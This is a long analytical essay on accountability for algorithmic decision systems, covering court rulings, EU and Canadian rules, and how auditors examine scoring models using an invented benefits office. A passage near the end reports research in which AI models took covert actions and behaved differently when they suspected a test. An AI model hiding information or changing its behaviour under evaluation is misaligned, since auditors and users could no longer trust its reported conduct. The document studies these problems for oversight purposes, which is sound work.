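The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough, and that the maker and operator of a machine that learns from experience may both be unable to. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover everything they do.

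Somebody decided to use the model knowing that nobody could fully predict its behaviour, even though nobody at the benefits office or the vendor decided that an old address should push a claim over 70. A dog's owner can't excuse a bite by saying that she never knows what the dog will do. Similarly, the manager controls whether the model runs, where the threshold is and what happens to people above it, and she can answer for those choices. This is close to Kroll's point that somebody must have judged the system good enough to use.

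The reply is more convincing about accountability than about blame. If the manager tested the model carefully and had no reason to suspect the address records, it would be unfair to blame her as if she had refused the claim on purpose. A tribunal can still make the office pay the claimant and look for others with old addresses. Once the office knows about the fault, it can no longer use the excuse that nobody could have predicted it.

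The reply also depends on the manager having had a real choice. If a ministry ordered her to use the model, or its vendor hid poor test results, the ministry or the vendor should answer for that.

### Opacity that suits the people in charge

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) deals mainly with opacity that decision-makers choose. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf pursues their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public authorities, and to varying degrees private decision-makers, are agents of the public. An agent who can keep its methods secret can also hide bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort. The public should therefore not accept, on an office's word alone, that its model has to stay secret.

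Officials often say that people would game an open system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The features that the system measures are imperfect stand-ins for what the office really wants to know.
- People can change those features.
- The change is worth the cost to them.
- The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible or correcting a mistake about them.

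The out-of-date address does not meet the last condition. If the office disclosed that mismatched addresses raise scores, honest claimants would update their records, which would make the files more accurate. Claimants also could not game the office's choice of training data, because they do not control it.

Vendors' appeals to trade secrecy also have limits. When a city commissions a model, the price already covers the vendor's development costs, so the vendor does not need secrecy to recover them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the usual argument, that companies will not invest in new products if competitors can copy them, is more plausible when the city buys a product off the shelf. Even then, the vendor has more to fear from a competitor than from a tribunal's expert, and the office can disclose different things to each.

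They propose using patterns of error to decide when an office should disclose more. Suppose the 360 flagged claims that the caseworker paid were all sound, and a check of the 2,400 claims below the threshold found 24 that the office should have refused. The model would then have made 15 times as many errors against claimants as in their favour. Under the proposal, the office would have to justify this imbalance, perhaps by saying that a needless check delays a claimant only briefly, or disclose more about the model.

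Their argument shows that decision-makers can gain from opacity, but not how often they choose it for that reason. One of their examples is an Amazon recruitment tool that disadvantaged women. Amazon discovered the bias through its own tests, so the case is better evidence that a system can hide bias than that a company kept bias secret for gain. The pay records in the nH Predict lawsuit may be better evidence of secrecy for gain.

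### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

Judges have had to decide how much an authority must explain when it uses a system that others can't inspect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man who pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The trial judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

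Loomis argued that the company's secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. An expert testified for him that judges did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the sentence, because the trial judge had explained that other, independent factors supported it. It also reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into his score.

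According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, the ruling bars judges from using COMPAS to make a sentence longer or shorter, and requires officials to warn them that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) adds that judges should explain that the score is only one of many factors.

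The court accepted a closed component because a judge had made the decision and given other grounds for it. Its reasoning is weakest on whether the score was decisive, where it relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but in the experiments that Green describes, risk scores changed how people weighed a case without their realising it. Warning a judge that the method is secret doesn't enable him to correct for it. A chance to check the inputs is more useful than such a warning, but the claimant at the benefits office doesn't have one.

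### Teachers who could not check their scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a commercial model called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district treated low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. The vendor kept its method secret, so the teachers could not recalculate their scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' main due process claim go to trial. The judge reasoned that a clerical mistake or faulty code could produce a wrong score, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. He did not order the vendor to reveal its method. He said that if an authority cannot treat people fairly while using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy without disclosing the algorithm.

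Here the court examined the scoring model, because a hearing was of little use to a teacher who could challenge everything except the score that put her job at risk. But the judge was concerned with whether someone could check the calculation, which does not require understanding why the model weighs pupils' results as it does. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. A poor model could therefore pass the judge's test if teachers could recalculate its scores.

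The parties settled later that year, so the case ended without a final judgment on whether the district had violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

### France and Italy

A French law of 2018 allowed public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council upheld this in decision 2018-765 DC, on strict conditions. An authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, if an affected person asks, explain the main features of how it works. If it can't explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. It must also decide any appeal without relying on the algorithm alone.

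The Council also held that an authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm was applied to her. It concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to the component view, although the right of appeal concerns the procedure. The restriction covers only fully automated decisions, so an authority might avoid it by having a caseworker review every refusal, as the benefits office does.

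The Italian Council of State considered both the procedure and the component in judgment 8472/2019. The education ministry had used a program to assign teachers to posts, and some complained that it had sent them far from home for no reason they could discover. The judges accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion. But they held that people must be able to learn that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic, that a human must be able to check and overrule it, and that it must not discriminate.

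The judges said people should be able to know, among other things, who made the algorithm and how, which data it uses and what priorities it applies. They also refused to let suppliers rely on confidentiality, reasoning that a company that provides tools for the use of public power accepts the transparency this requires. The judges in Wisconsin had been much more tolerant of a vendor's secrecy.

The Italian ministry's program applied rules that people had written, so there was a logic to disclose. A ministry that used a machine-learning model might be unable to meet the same standard even if its vendor disclosed everything.

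### A secret list of risk indicators

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. As a result, neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. Officials did not have to tell people they had been flagged.

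The court weighed this secrecy about the model against the safeguards in the procedure and found the safeguards too weak. Better outside checks might therefore have made up for some of the secrecy.

Of the rulings, this one is closest to the case of the invented benefits office. A flag from SyRI did not cut a person's benefits and only marked that person for possible investigation, but the court still found that it significantly affected their private life. The benefits office therefore could not assume its flags are harmless just because a caseworker makes the final decision.

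### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that significantly affect people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a score that one company produces and another uses.

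A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in what the lender does. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Without this ruling, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

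To decide whether the rule applies, a judge therefore has to examine the procedure to see how closely people follow the score. If they follow it closely enough, the duty to explain falls on whoever produces the score. This is very close to the second premise of the component argument, that the grounds for a decision lie inside the model when the model settles the outcome. It also helps with the problem of many hands, because neither company can simply blame the other.

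The court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Such scoring is still allowed if it falls under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption applied.

It is unclear whether the benefits office's scores would count as decisions. The caseworker pays 60 per cent of the flagged claims, whereas the banks refused almost everyone with a low score. But if the claims she refused were exactly those that scored above 85, every score above 85 would lead to a refusal. A court that saw only the overall refusal rate would miss this, and the claimant could not point it out, because only the office has the figures.

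The ruling also gives employers a reason to tell staff to overrule a few scores a month, so that the scores no longer appear decisive. The court did not set a percentage of scores that staff must overrule, and employers could easily meet a fixed one this way.

### An explanation of what actually happened

In 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. Disagreement remained over what the company had to do to comply, so another Austrian court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

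That court had appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value the formula gave her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over twelve months, so the customer could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A formula alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it, and a detailed description of every step would not be concise enough. But the court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decision. It suggested that telling the customer how far different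 data would have changed the result might be enough.

In this ruling, "procedure" means how the company used her data to reach the score, not the whole process that ended with the phone operator's refusal. The court therefore focused on the scoring component, but it did not require the company to make the whole mechanism understandable. An explanation could be lawful even if the person receiving it could not follow the calculation.

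The words "actually applied" count against the substitution view. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and the information it sent her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the real assessment had been different, since the phone company had rejected her as a credit risk. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any such difference. A sound argument for refusing her would not have met this duty if Dun & Bradstreet had reached its score in some other way.

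The benefits office could nearly meet the same duty. It could correct the claimant's address, rerun the model and tell her that she would have scored 66. This would be harder if her file were accurate. If the office changed 20 details one at a time and the score stayed above 70 every time, she would learn that none of them alone had made the difference, but not what had. The office could fit a simpler formula to the model's scores and describe that instead. But the formula might be wrong in her case, as Rudin warns, and the court did not decide whether an approximation counts as an account of what the office did.

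The court also did not give the customer everything she would need to verify the explanation herself. She can see her personal data and correct it. If the company claims that other information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. The court found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access whenever access would compromise trade secrets. The following month, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body about the ruling.

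### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR duty to explain the logic covers only automated decisions, so an office might avoid it by showing that its caseworkers really decide. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even if a person makes the final choice, as long as the organisation decides "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

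High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The claimant could therefore use Article 86 to learn that her file went to the caseworker because of a score. The office might object that the caseworker based the refusal on the file, not the score, but it would struggle to deny that the system had a role. Article 86 calls for one explanation that covers both the procedure and the component, but it doesn't make clear whether the system's "role" includes why she scored 74.

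Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, so a lawyer could argue that the right already exists. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so claimants may not be able to rely on it with confidence until December 2027.

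### What disclosure has done for people in Canada

A directive introduced in 2019 requires Canada's federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. The department answers a questionnaire about matters such as whether the system affects people's rights, uses sensitive data or leaves room for human review. The weighted answers put the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. This is a form of process transparency, because a published assessment can describe a system's purpose and safeguards without explaining its calculations.

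One such system sorts applications for temporary resident visas by risk before officers deal with them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's published assessment and a peer review of the system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants often had to work out the criteria by comparing their cases.

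The researchers also found that the assessment did not adequately capture how applicants experienced waiting. A delay that an official may consider minor can mean months apart from family or the loss of a job for the applicant. The invented benefits office overlooks the same harm if it counts the caseworker's eventual payments to 360 people as successes without recording how long they waited.

The study is weaker evidence about applicants in general. People who write about visas on Reddit are probably more confused or dissatisfied than other applicants. They also can't easily tell whether the sorting system, an officer or another tool affected their application. The department uses a separate program, Chinook, to summarise files, and lawyers have complained about generic refusals in connection with it. Without a comparison group, the study can't establish whether the published assessment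 helped. It does show that the government answered different questions from the ones many applicants were asking.

In November 2025 Canada also published a register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Departments used 86 per cent of the systems internally. The entries described what the systems could do and who had developed them, but contained little about how staff used their own judgement, what training they received or how they dealt with uncertain results. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability".

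They studied only the entries, so a department may have good training and records that it did not mention. The government also introduced the register partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work, which doesn't require much detail about individual decisions. A similar register could still help the refused claimant a little by telling her that the benefits office uses a scoring model. She could then ask about her own score.

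Neither study measured whether disclosure helped people win appeals or correct mistakes, but both cast doubt on whether publishing a general description is enough. Bovens's definition suggests that there must also be a forum with the power to make the department answer questions about a particular case. This is a problem for defenders of the procedure view only if they think publication alone makes a process accountable.

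### What the courts have in common

The judges worked under different laws, so their rulings do not form a single doctrine. They looked at different parts of the process, and the benefits office would have to meet different requirements under each approach.

| Ruling | What the judges mainly looked to | What the same approach would ask of the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis, 2016 | Procedure | Independent grounds for each refusal, and a chance to check the inputs |
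| Houston teachers, 2017 | Component | A way for claimants to have their scores recalculated |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Both | A detailed explanation of any decision that no person makes |
| Italian Council of State, 2019 | Both | An intelligible account of the model, and a caseworker able to overrule it |
| SyRI, 2020 | Both | Outside checks on the model, and notice to the people it flags |
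| SCHUFA, 2023 | Procedure, to find out whether the score decides | Figures on how closely refusals follow scores |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | Component | Which data affected the score, and what would have changed it |

Judges have generally demanded more openness about a component when it has more influence on the outcome. In Wisconsin, the court allowed a secret score because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. In Houston, where a teacher could lose her job over a low score, secrecy about the calculation was enough to send the case to trial. SCHUFA makes the component's influence on the outcome an explicit test. SyRI fits this pattern less neatly because a flag led only to a possible investigation, but the government had combined large amounts of personal data without telling the people it flagged.

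The judges asked for things people could use, such as correct inputs, a score that someone could recalculate, or a plain account of which data mattered. None of them required an authority to make every step of a model's calculation understandable to the public. This favours the procedure view over a strict component view. But except in Wisconsin, the courts did not accept a respectable procedure as enough when the people affected could not challenge the score itself.

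The rulings offer less guidance on models too complex for anyone to understand. COMPAS and EVAAS were secret, and the Italian program followed rules that people had written. The judges in The Hague could not establish what kind of model SyRI used because the government would not tell them. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure or stopping the authority from relying on the system. If a vendor discloses everything and its engineers still can't explain a score, the French Constitutional Council's reasoning would rule out letting the model decide alone. The Court of Justice would still demand an explanation, but it has not yet had to decide what to do if nobody can give an accurate one.

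Under SCHUFA, the claimant must persuade a court that the score was decisive before she can require an explanation of it as an automated decision. She doesn't know how many people with a score of 74 the caseworker refused, but the office does, so the tribunal could help her by asking for that figure at the start of every appeal.

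## What auditors can establish, and with what access

If the tribunal asks how many people with a score of 74 the caseworker refused, it has to trust the office's answer unless somebody checks it. That is the job of an auditor, who independently examines whether an organisation, or something it uses, meets a stated standard. What she can establish depends largely on what the organisation lets her see.

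### Four levels of access

An auditor of the benefits office could ask for four kinds of access. The first is access to process records, which are the logs, letters and statistics that the office keeps about its own work. The second is query access, which lets her submit real or invented files to the model and read the scores. The third is access to documents on how the model was built, including the training data, the vendor's test results and its reasons for design choices. The fourth is access to the model's internals, which lets her inspect its code and its weights, the numbers set during training.

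*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions. It uses "black-box access" for querying a system, "white-box access" for examining its internals, and "outside-the-box access" for information about how developers built and deployed it. For the benefits office, it helps to split the outside-the-box information in two, because the vendor holds the documents on the model's development and the office holds the process records.

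| Access | What are the rules? | Who did what? | How do cases come out overall? | Why did this case come out as it did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process records | The published rules and the threshold, but not the rule behind the score | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes, though finding errors means rechecking files | The inputs, the score and the stated reasons |
| Queries | Rough patterns in the scores | No | Scores only, not decisions | Which changes to the file would change the score |
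| Documents on the making | What the vendor trained the model to predict, and why | Who built, tested and approved the model | The vendor's own test results | Clues at most |
| Internals | The full calculation, which may still make no sense to anyone | No | No | The path from file to score, and sometimes its causes |

The office already holds everything in the first row, which covers most of the first three questions, so the vendor's trade secrets are no reason to refuse an audit of the process. The auditor needs access to the model mainly for the fourth question, and even then querying it may be enough, for example by rerunning the claimant's file with the correct address.

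### Why queries alone are too little

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors had examined the most advanced AI models mainly by querying them. The paper gives several reasons why querying is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the benefits vendor had added a filter that raised certain scores after the model produced them, an auditor would see only the combined result. And a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

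With access to the internals, auditors can calculate how a small change in each input would change the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that make the system fail. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tell liberal and conservative users what each wants to hear. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was answering, that would be stronger evidence that it treats them alike than a failure to find examples by querying it. The benefits model would probably fail a test like this even if nobody meant it to discriminate, because addresses and incomes reveal much about which group a claimant belongs to.

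The argument is strongest for large general-purpose models, which accept almost any text. The benefits model, by contrast, reads a file and returns a number, so an auditor could run all 3,000 of last year's files and many altered copies of each. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. A vendor's documents describe the model the vendor meant to build, which may differ from the one it delivered. But the auditor still needs those documents to learn that the vendor trained the model on past refusals, because queries cannot reveal this.

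Developers often object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, or through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, even though a leak there could do far more damage than a leaked benefits model. A city office could afford a few days of auditing at the developer's premises, though some of the other arrangements would be expensive.

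### Auditing while the system is being built

Outside audits usually start once a system is in use and may already have harmed people. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose that a developer's own auditors work alongside the engineers before launch. Their audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm.
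2. Mapping: they identify who is building it and how its parts fit together, and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. Collecting documents: they gather descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses and performance.
4. Testing: they try inputs chosen to trigger the failures on the list, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the organisation's stated principles, and the developer decides whether to fix the system, limit its use or abandon it.

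Raji and colleagues take the list of failures from safety engineering. They also borrow a tool from makers of medical devices, who must keep a file on each design's history. A similar file for a model would let people reconstruct the main decisions years later.

If someone at the benefits vendor had asked during mapping what happens when a city's address register is out of date, the testers would have tried files with old addresses and could have found the fault before a claimant was refused. However, Raji and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented clients, one that wants a smile detector for photo booths and one that wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The paper therefore explains how such an audit would proceed but does not show that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues also admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

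*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the information auditors should see into structural, procedural, operational and technical. Its clearest case for unrestricted access is structural information, such as who reports to whom and who answers for decisions about catastrophic risks. Sharing this information risks modest embarrassment for the company at most, and an audit of how the company is run will be superficial without it.

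*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. The depth of access would depend on the risks a system seems to pose and on how certain the auditor needs to be. At the benefits office, meeting notes might show whether the manager set the threshold at 70 because of evidence about doubtful claims or because one caseworker can read only 600 files a year.

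### Two groups of claimants

Suppose an auditor divides last year's scored claims between two groups of claimants, A and B, using only the office's records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model scored | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims it flagged | 300 (15%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flagged claims the caseworker refused | 150 (50% of flagged) | 90 (30% of flagged) |
| Flagged claims she paid | 150 (7.5% of scored) | 210 (21% of scored) |

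The model flags group B's claims twice as often as group A's, yet the caseworker refuses a smaller share of the flagged claims from group B. If she holds both groups to the same standard, this suggests that the model flags people in group B on weaker grounds. People in group B also face more needless checks, since 21 per cent of them wait for a caseworker and then get their money, compared with 7.5 per cent of group A. The difference in refusal rates is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 flagged claims in each group, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 percentage points.

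Economists have used this kind of comparison, called an outcome test, to look for bias in lending and police searches. It is not proof, because a claim the caseworker refused did not necessarily deserve refusal. She could produce the whole difference by being lenient with group B or harsh with group A.

The figures would not settle the matter even if she never made a mistake. Suppose that, in both groups alike, 20 per cent of claims scoring 70 to 89 fail to meet the legal conditions, and 80 per cent of claims scoring 90 or more. If A's flagged claims divide evenly between the two bands, the number that fail is

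150 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.8 = 150.

If 250 of B's flagged claims are in the lower band and 50 in the upper one, the number is

250 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 90.

These refusals match the table exactly, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups. The rates differ only because more of B's claims lie just above the threshold. The auditor should therefore compare claims with similar scores. If 30 per cent of A's claims in the lower band failed and only 10 per cent of B's did, she would have a much better case against the model.

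She would also have to find out why the model flags group B so often. Perhaps people in that group move house more, and the city is slow to update its register. That would explain the flags without justifying them. The records can show the difference between the groups, but she would have to query the model to learn which details in the files cause it.

An auditor who reported a different figure might find nothing wrong. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employment, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If selection means getting paid without a check, the rates are 70 per cent for B and 85 per cent for A, a ratio of 0.82, so the office passes. If selection means getting paid in the end, the rates are 91 and 92.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.98.

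### The claims that nobody checks

The caseworker sees only flagged claims, so her decisions reveal nothing about the 2,400 that the office pays on the score alone. The auditor can draw 300 of these at random and check whether each claimant really qualified. If a share p of all such payments are mistaken, the chance that she finds no mistakes in her sample is about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate were 1 per cent, an auditor who checked 300 claims would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of finding no mistakes. If she finds none, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, or roughly 24 claims in the full set. If she finds three, her best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6 per cent.

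Casper and colleagues are right that a limited number of queries cannot rule out rare failures, but an auditor can estimate an upper limit on how common they are by checking a random sample of real claims. This requires no access to the model, and the result holds however the model works.

But this limit applies to the average error rate, and is much looser for small groups. About 88 of the 300 files would come from group B, and finding no mistakes among them shows only that B's error rate is below about 3.4 per cent. If 48 of the 2,400 claims came from people who had recently moved, the sample would contain about six of them. Even if all six were correct, the error rate for that group could still be nearly 40 per cent. An auditor worried about this group should check all 48 claims.

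The auditor must also check the claims against a source other than the office's database, because if she relied on the same data as the model, she would repeat its mistakes. Since the office paid all of these claims, she can use the sample only to find payments that it should have refused. To find people whom the office wrongly refused, she would have to recheck some of the 240 refusals.

### A hiring process, stage by stage

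*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of this kind at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. Its staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue. The vendor keeps the platform's matching and ranking methods secret, even from the agency. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9 per cent of the women and 11.87 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs. Shortlisting rates hardly differed for part-time and low-paid jobs.

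This is better evidence against relying on averages than for Galdón-Clavell's point about what an audit of the model alone would miss. The share of women among those hired reflects the whole process, including employers' decisions, so someone auditing the whole process could also make the mistake of relying on an average. The hiring figure is also uncertain because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

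The audit's list of missing records may be its most useful finding for other offices. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also didn't keep the keywords staff searched for, the candidates the platform left out, or the reasons for choosing a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell how far the differences came from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates. The data also had no information on qualifications and included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while preparing the data.

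The vendor's secrecy was only part of the problem. Staff could have logged their keywords without TalentClue's permission, which would have helped separate their influence from the platform's.

### How an audit can go wrong

An audit describes a system over a period, and the system may change without anyone recording it. Suppose the benefits model flagged 15 per cent of group B's claims until the vendor retrained it at the end of June, and 45 per cent afterwards. With 500 claims in each half of the year, it would flag 75 and then 225, for the total of 300 in the table. An auditor who visited in May would have found both groups flagged at the same rate. An auditor who had the whole year's figures but no version numbers would see a rate of 30 per cent and might look for a cause in the claimants.

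In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate also roughly halved, so the agency may not have become any fairer. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring. She has an interest in this because she works for Eticas, which carries out audits, but the figures support her recommendation. Cryptographic proofs that tie each score to a published version of the model would also expose unannounced changes.

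An auditor can also examine the wrong part of a process. New York City's rules for hiring tools, for instance, require auditors of scoring tools to report how many people in each group score above the median. At the benefits office, half of each group might score above the median (1,000 people in group A and 500 in group B), which gives a perfect ratio of 1. That ratio would be calculated correctly, but the office uses a threshold of 70, not the median, and at that threshold the model would send twice as large a share of group B as of group A to the caseworker.

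Some systems behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from their users. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

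This is a serious problem for anyone auditing language models or agents by querying them. Cen and Alur consider the results of such audits faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but auditors can no longer safely assume this for these models. The problem is much smaller for the benefits model, which has no obvious way to recognise a test unless the vendor builds one in. The auditor can guard against that by rerunning files the office has already scored. If the model version is the same, the scores should match those in the log.

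### What New York City's audits have found

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often they score above the median, and compares the groups. Employers do not have to reach any particular ratio, and the auditor does not have to examine what recruiters do with the tool's results.

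For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, and two employers could use the same tool when only one of them might have to audit it. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law or was never subject to it.

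The published audits are hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 found up to November 2024. An employer can publish an audit that pools data from many employers, so readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer's own applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, in one case with scores from a random number generator. Reports often lacked version numbers, so changes from one year to the next were hard to explain, and some employers replaced each old report with the new one.

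Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how each group's ratio would change if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group. In this worst case, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below four-fifths. If the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28 per cent, still too many to support some vendors' claims that these tools are free of bias.

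Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the staff rang the city's hotline to ask about AI hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

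### Laws that send auditors to the developer

Newer laws focus on the companies that build AI models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start in 2028 at the earliest and cover whether the developer has met its duties under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer must keep the full audit reports while it deploys an advanced model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026). New York's auditors have far less access, since neither they nor the employers they audit can usually see the vendor's training data.

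CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A June version of AB 1405, which CalMatters summarises, allowed the state to remove auditors who broke the rules and refer them for prosecution or other enforcement. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for future audit requirements.

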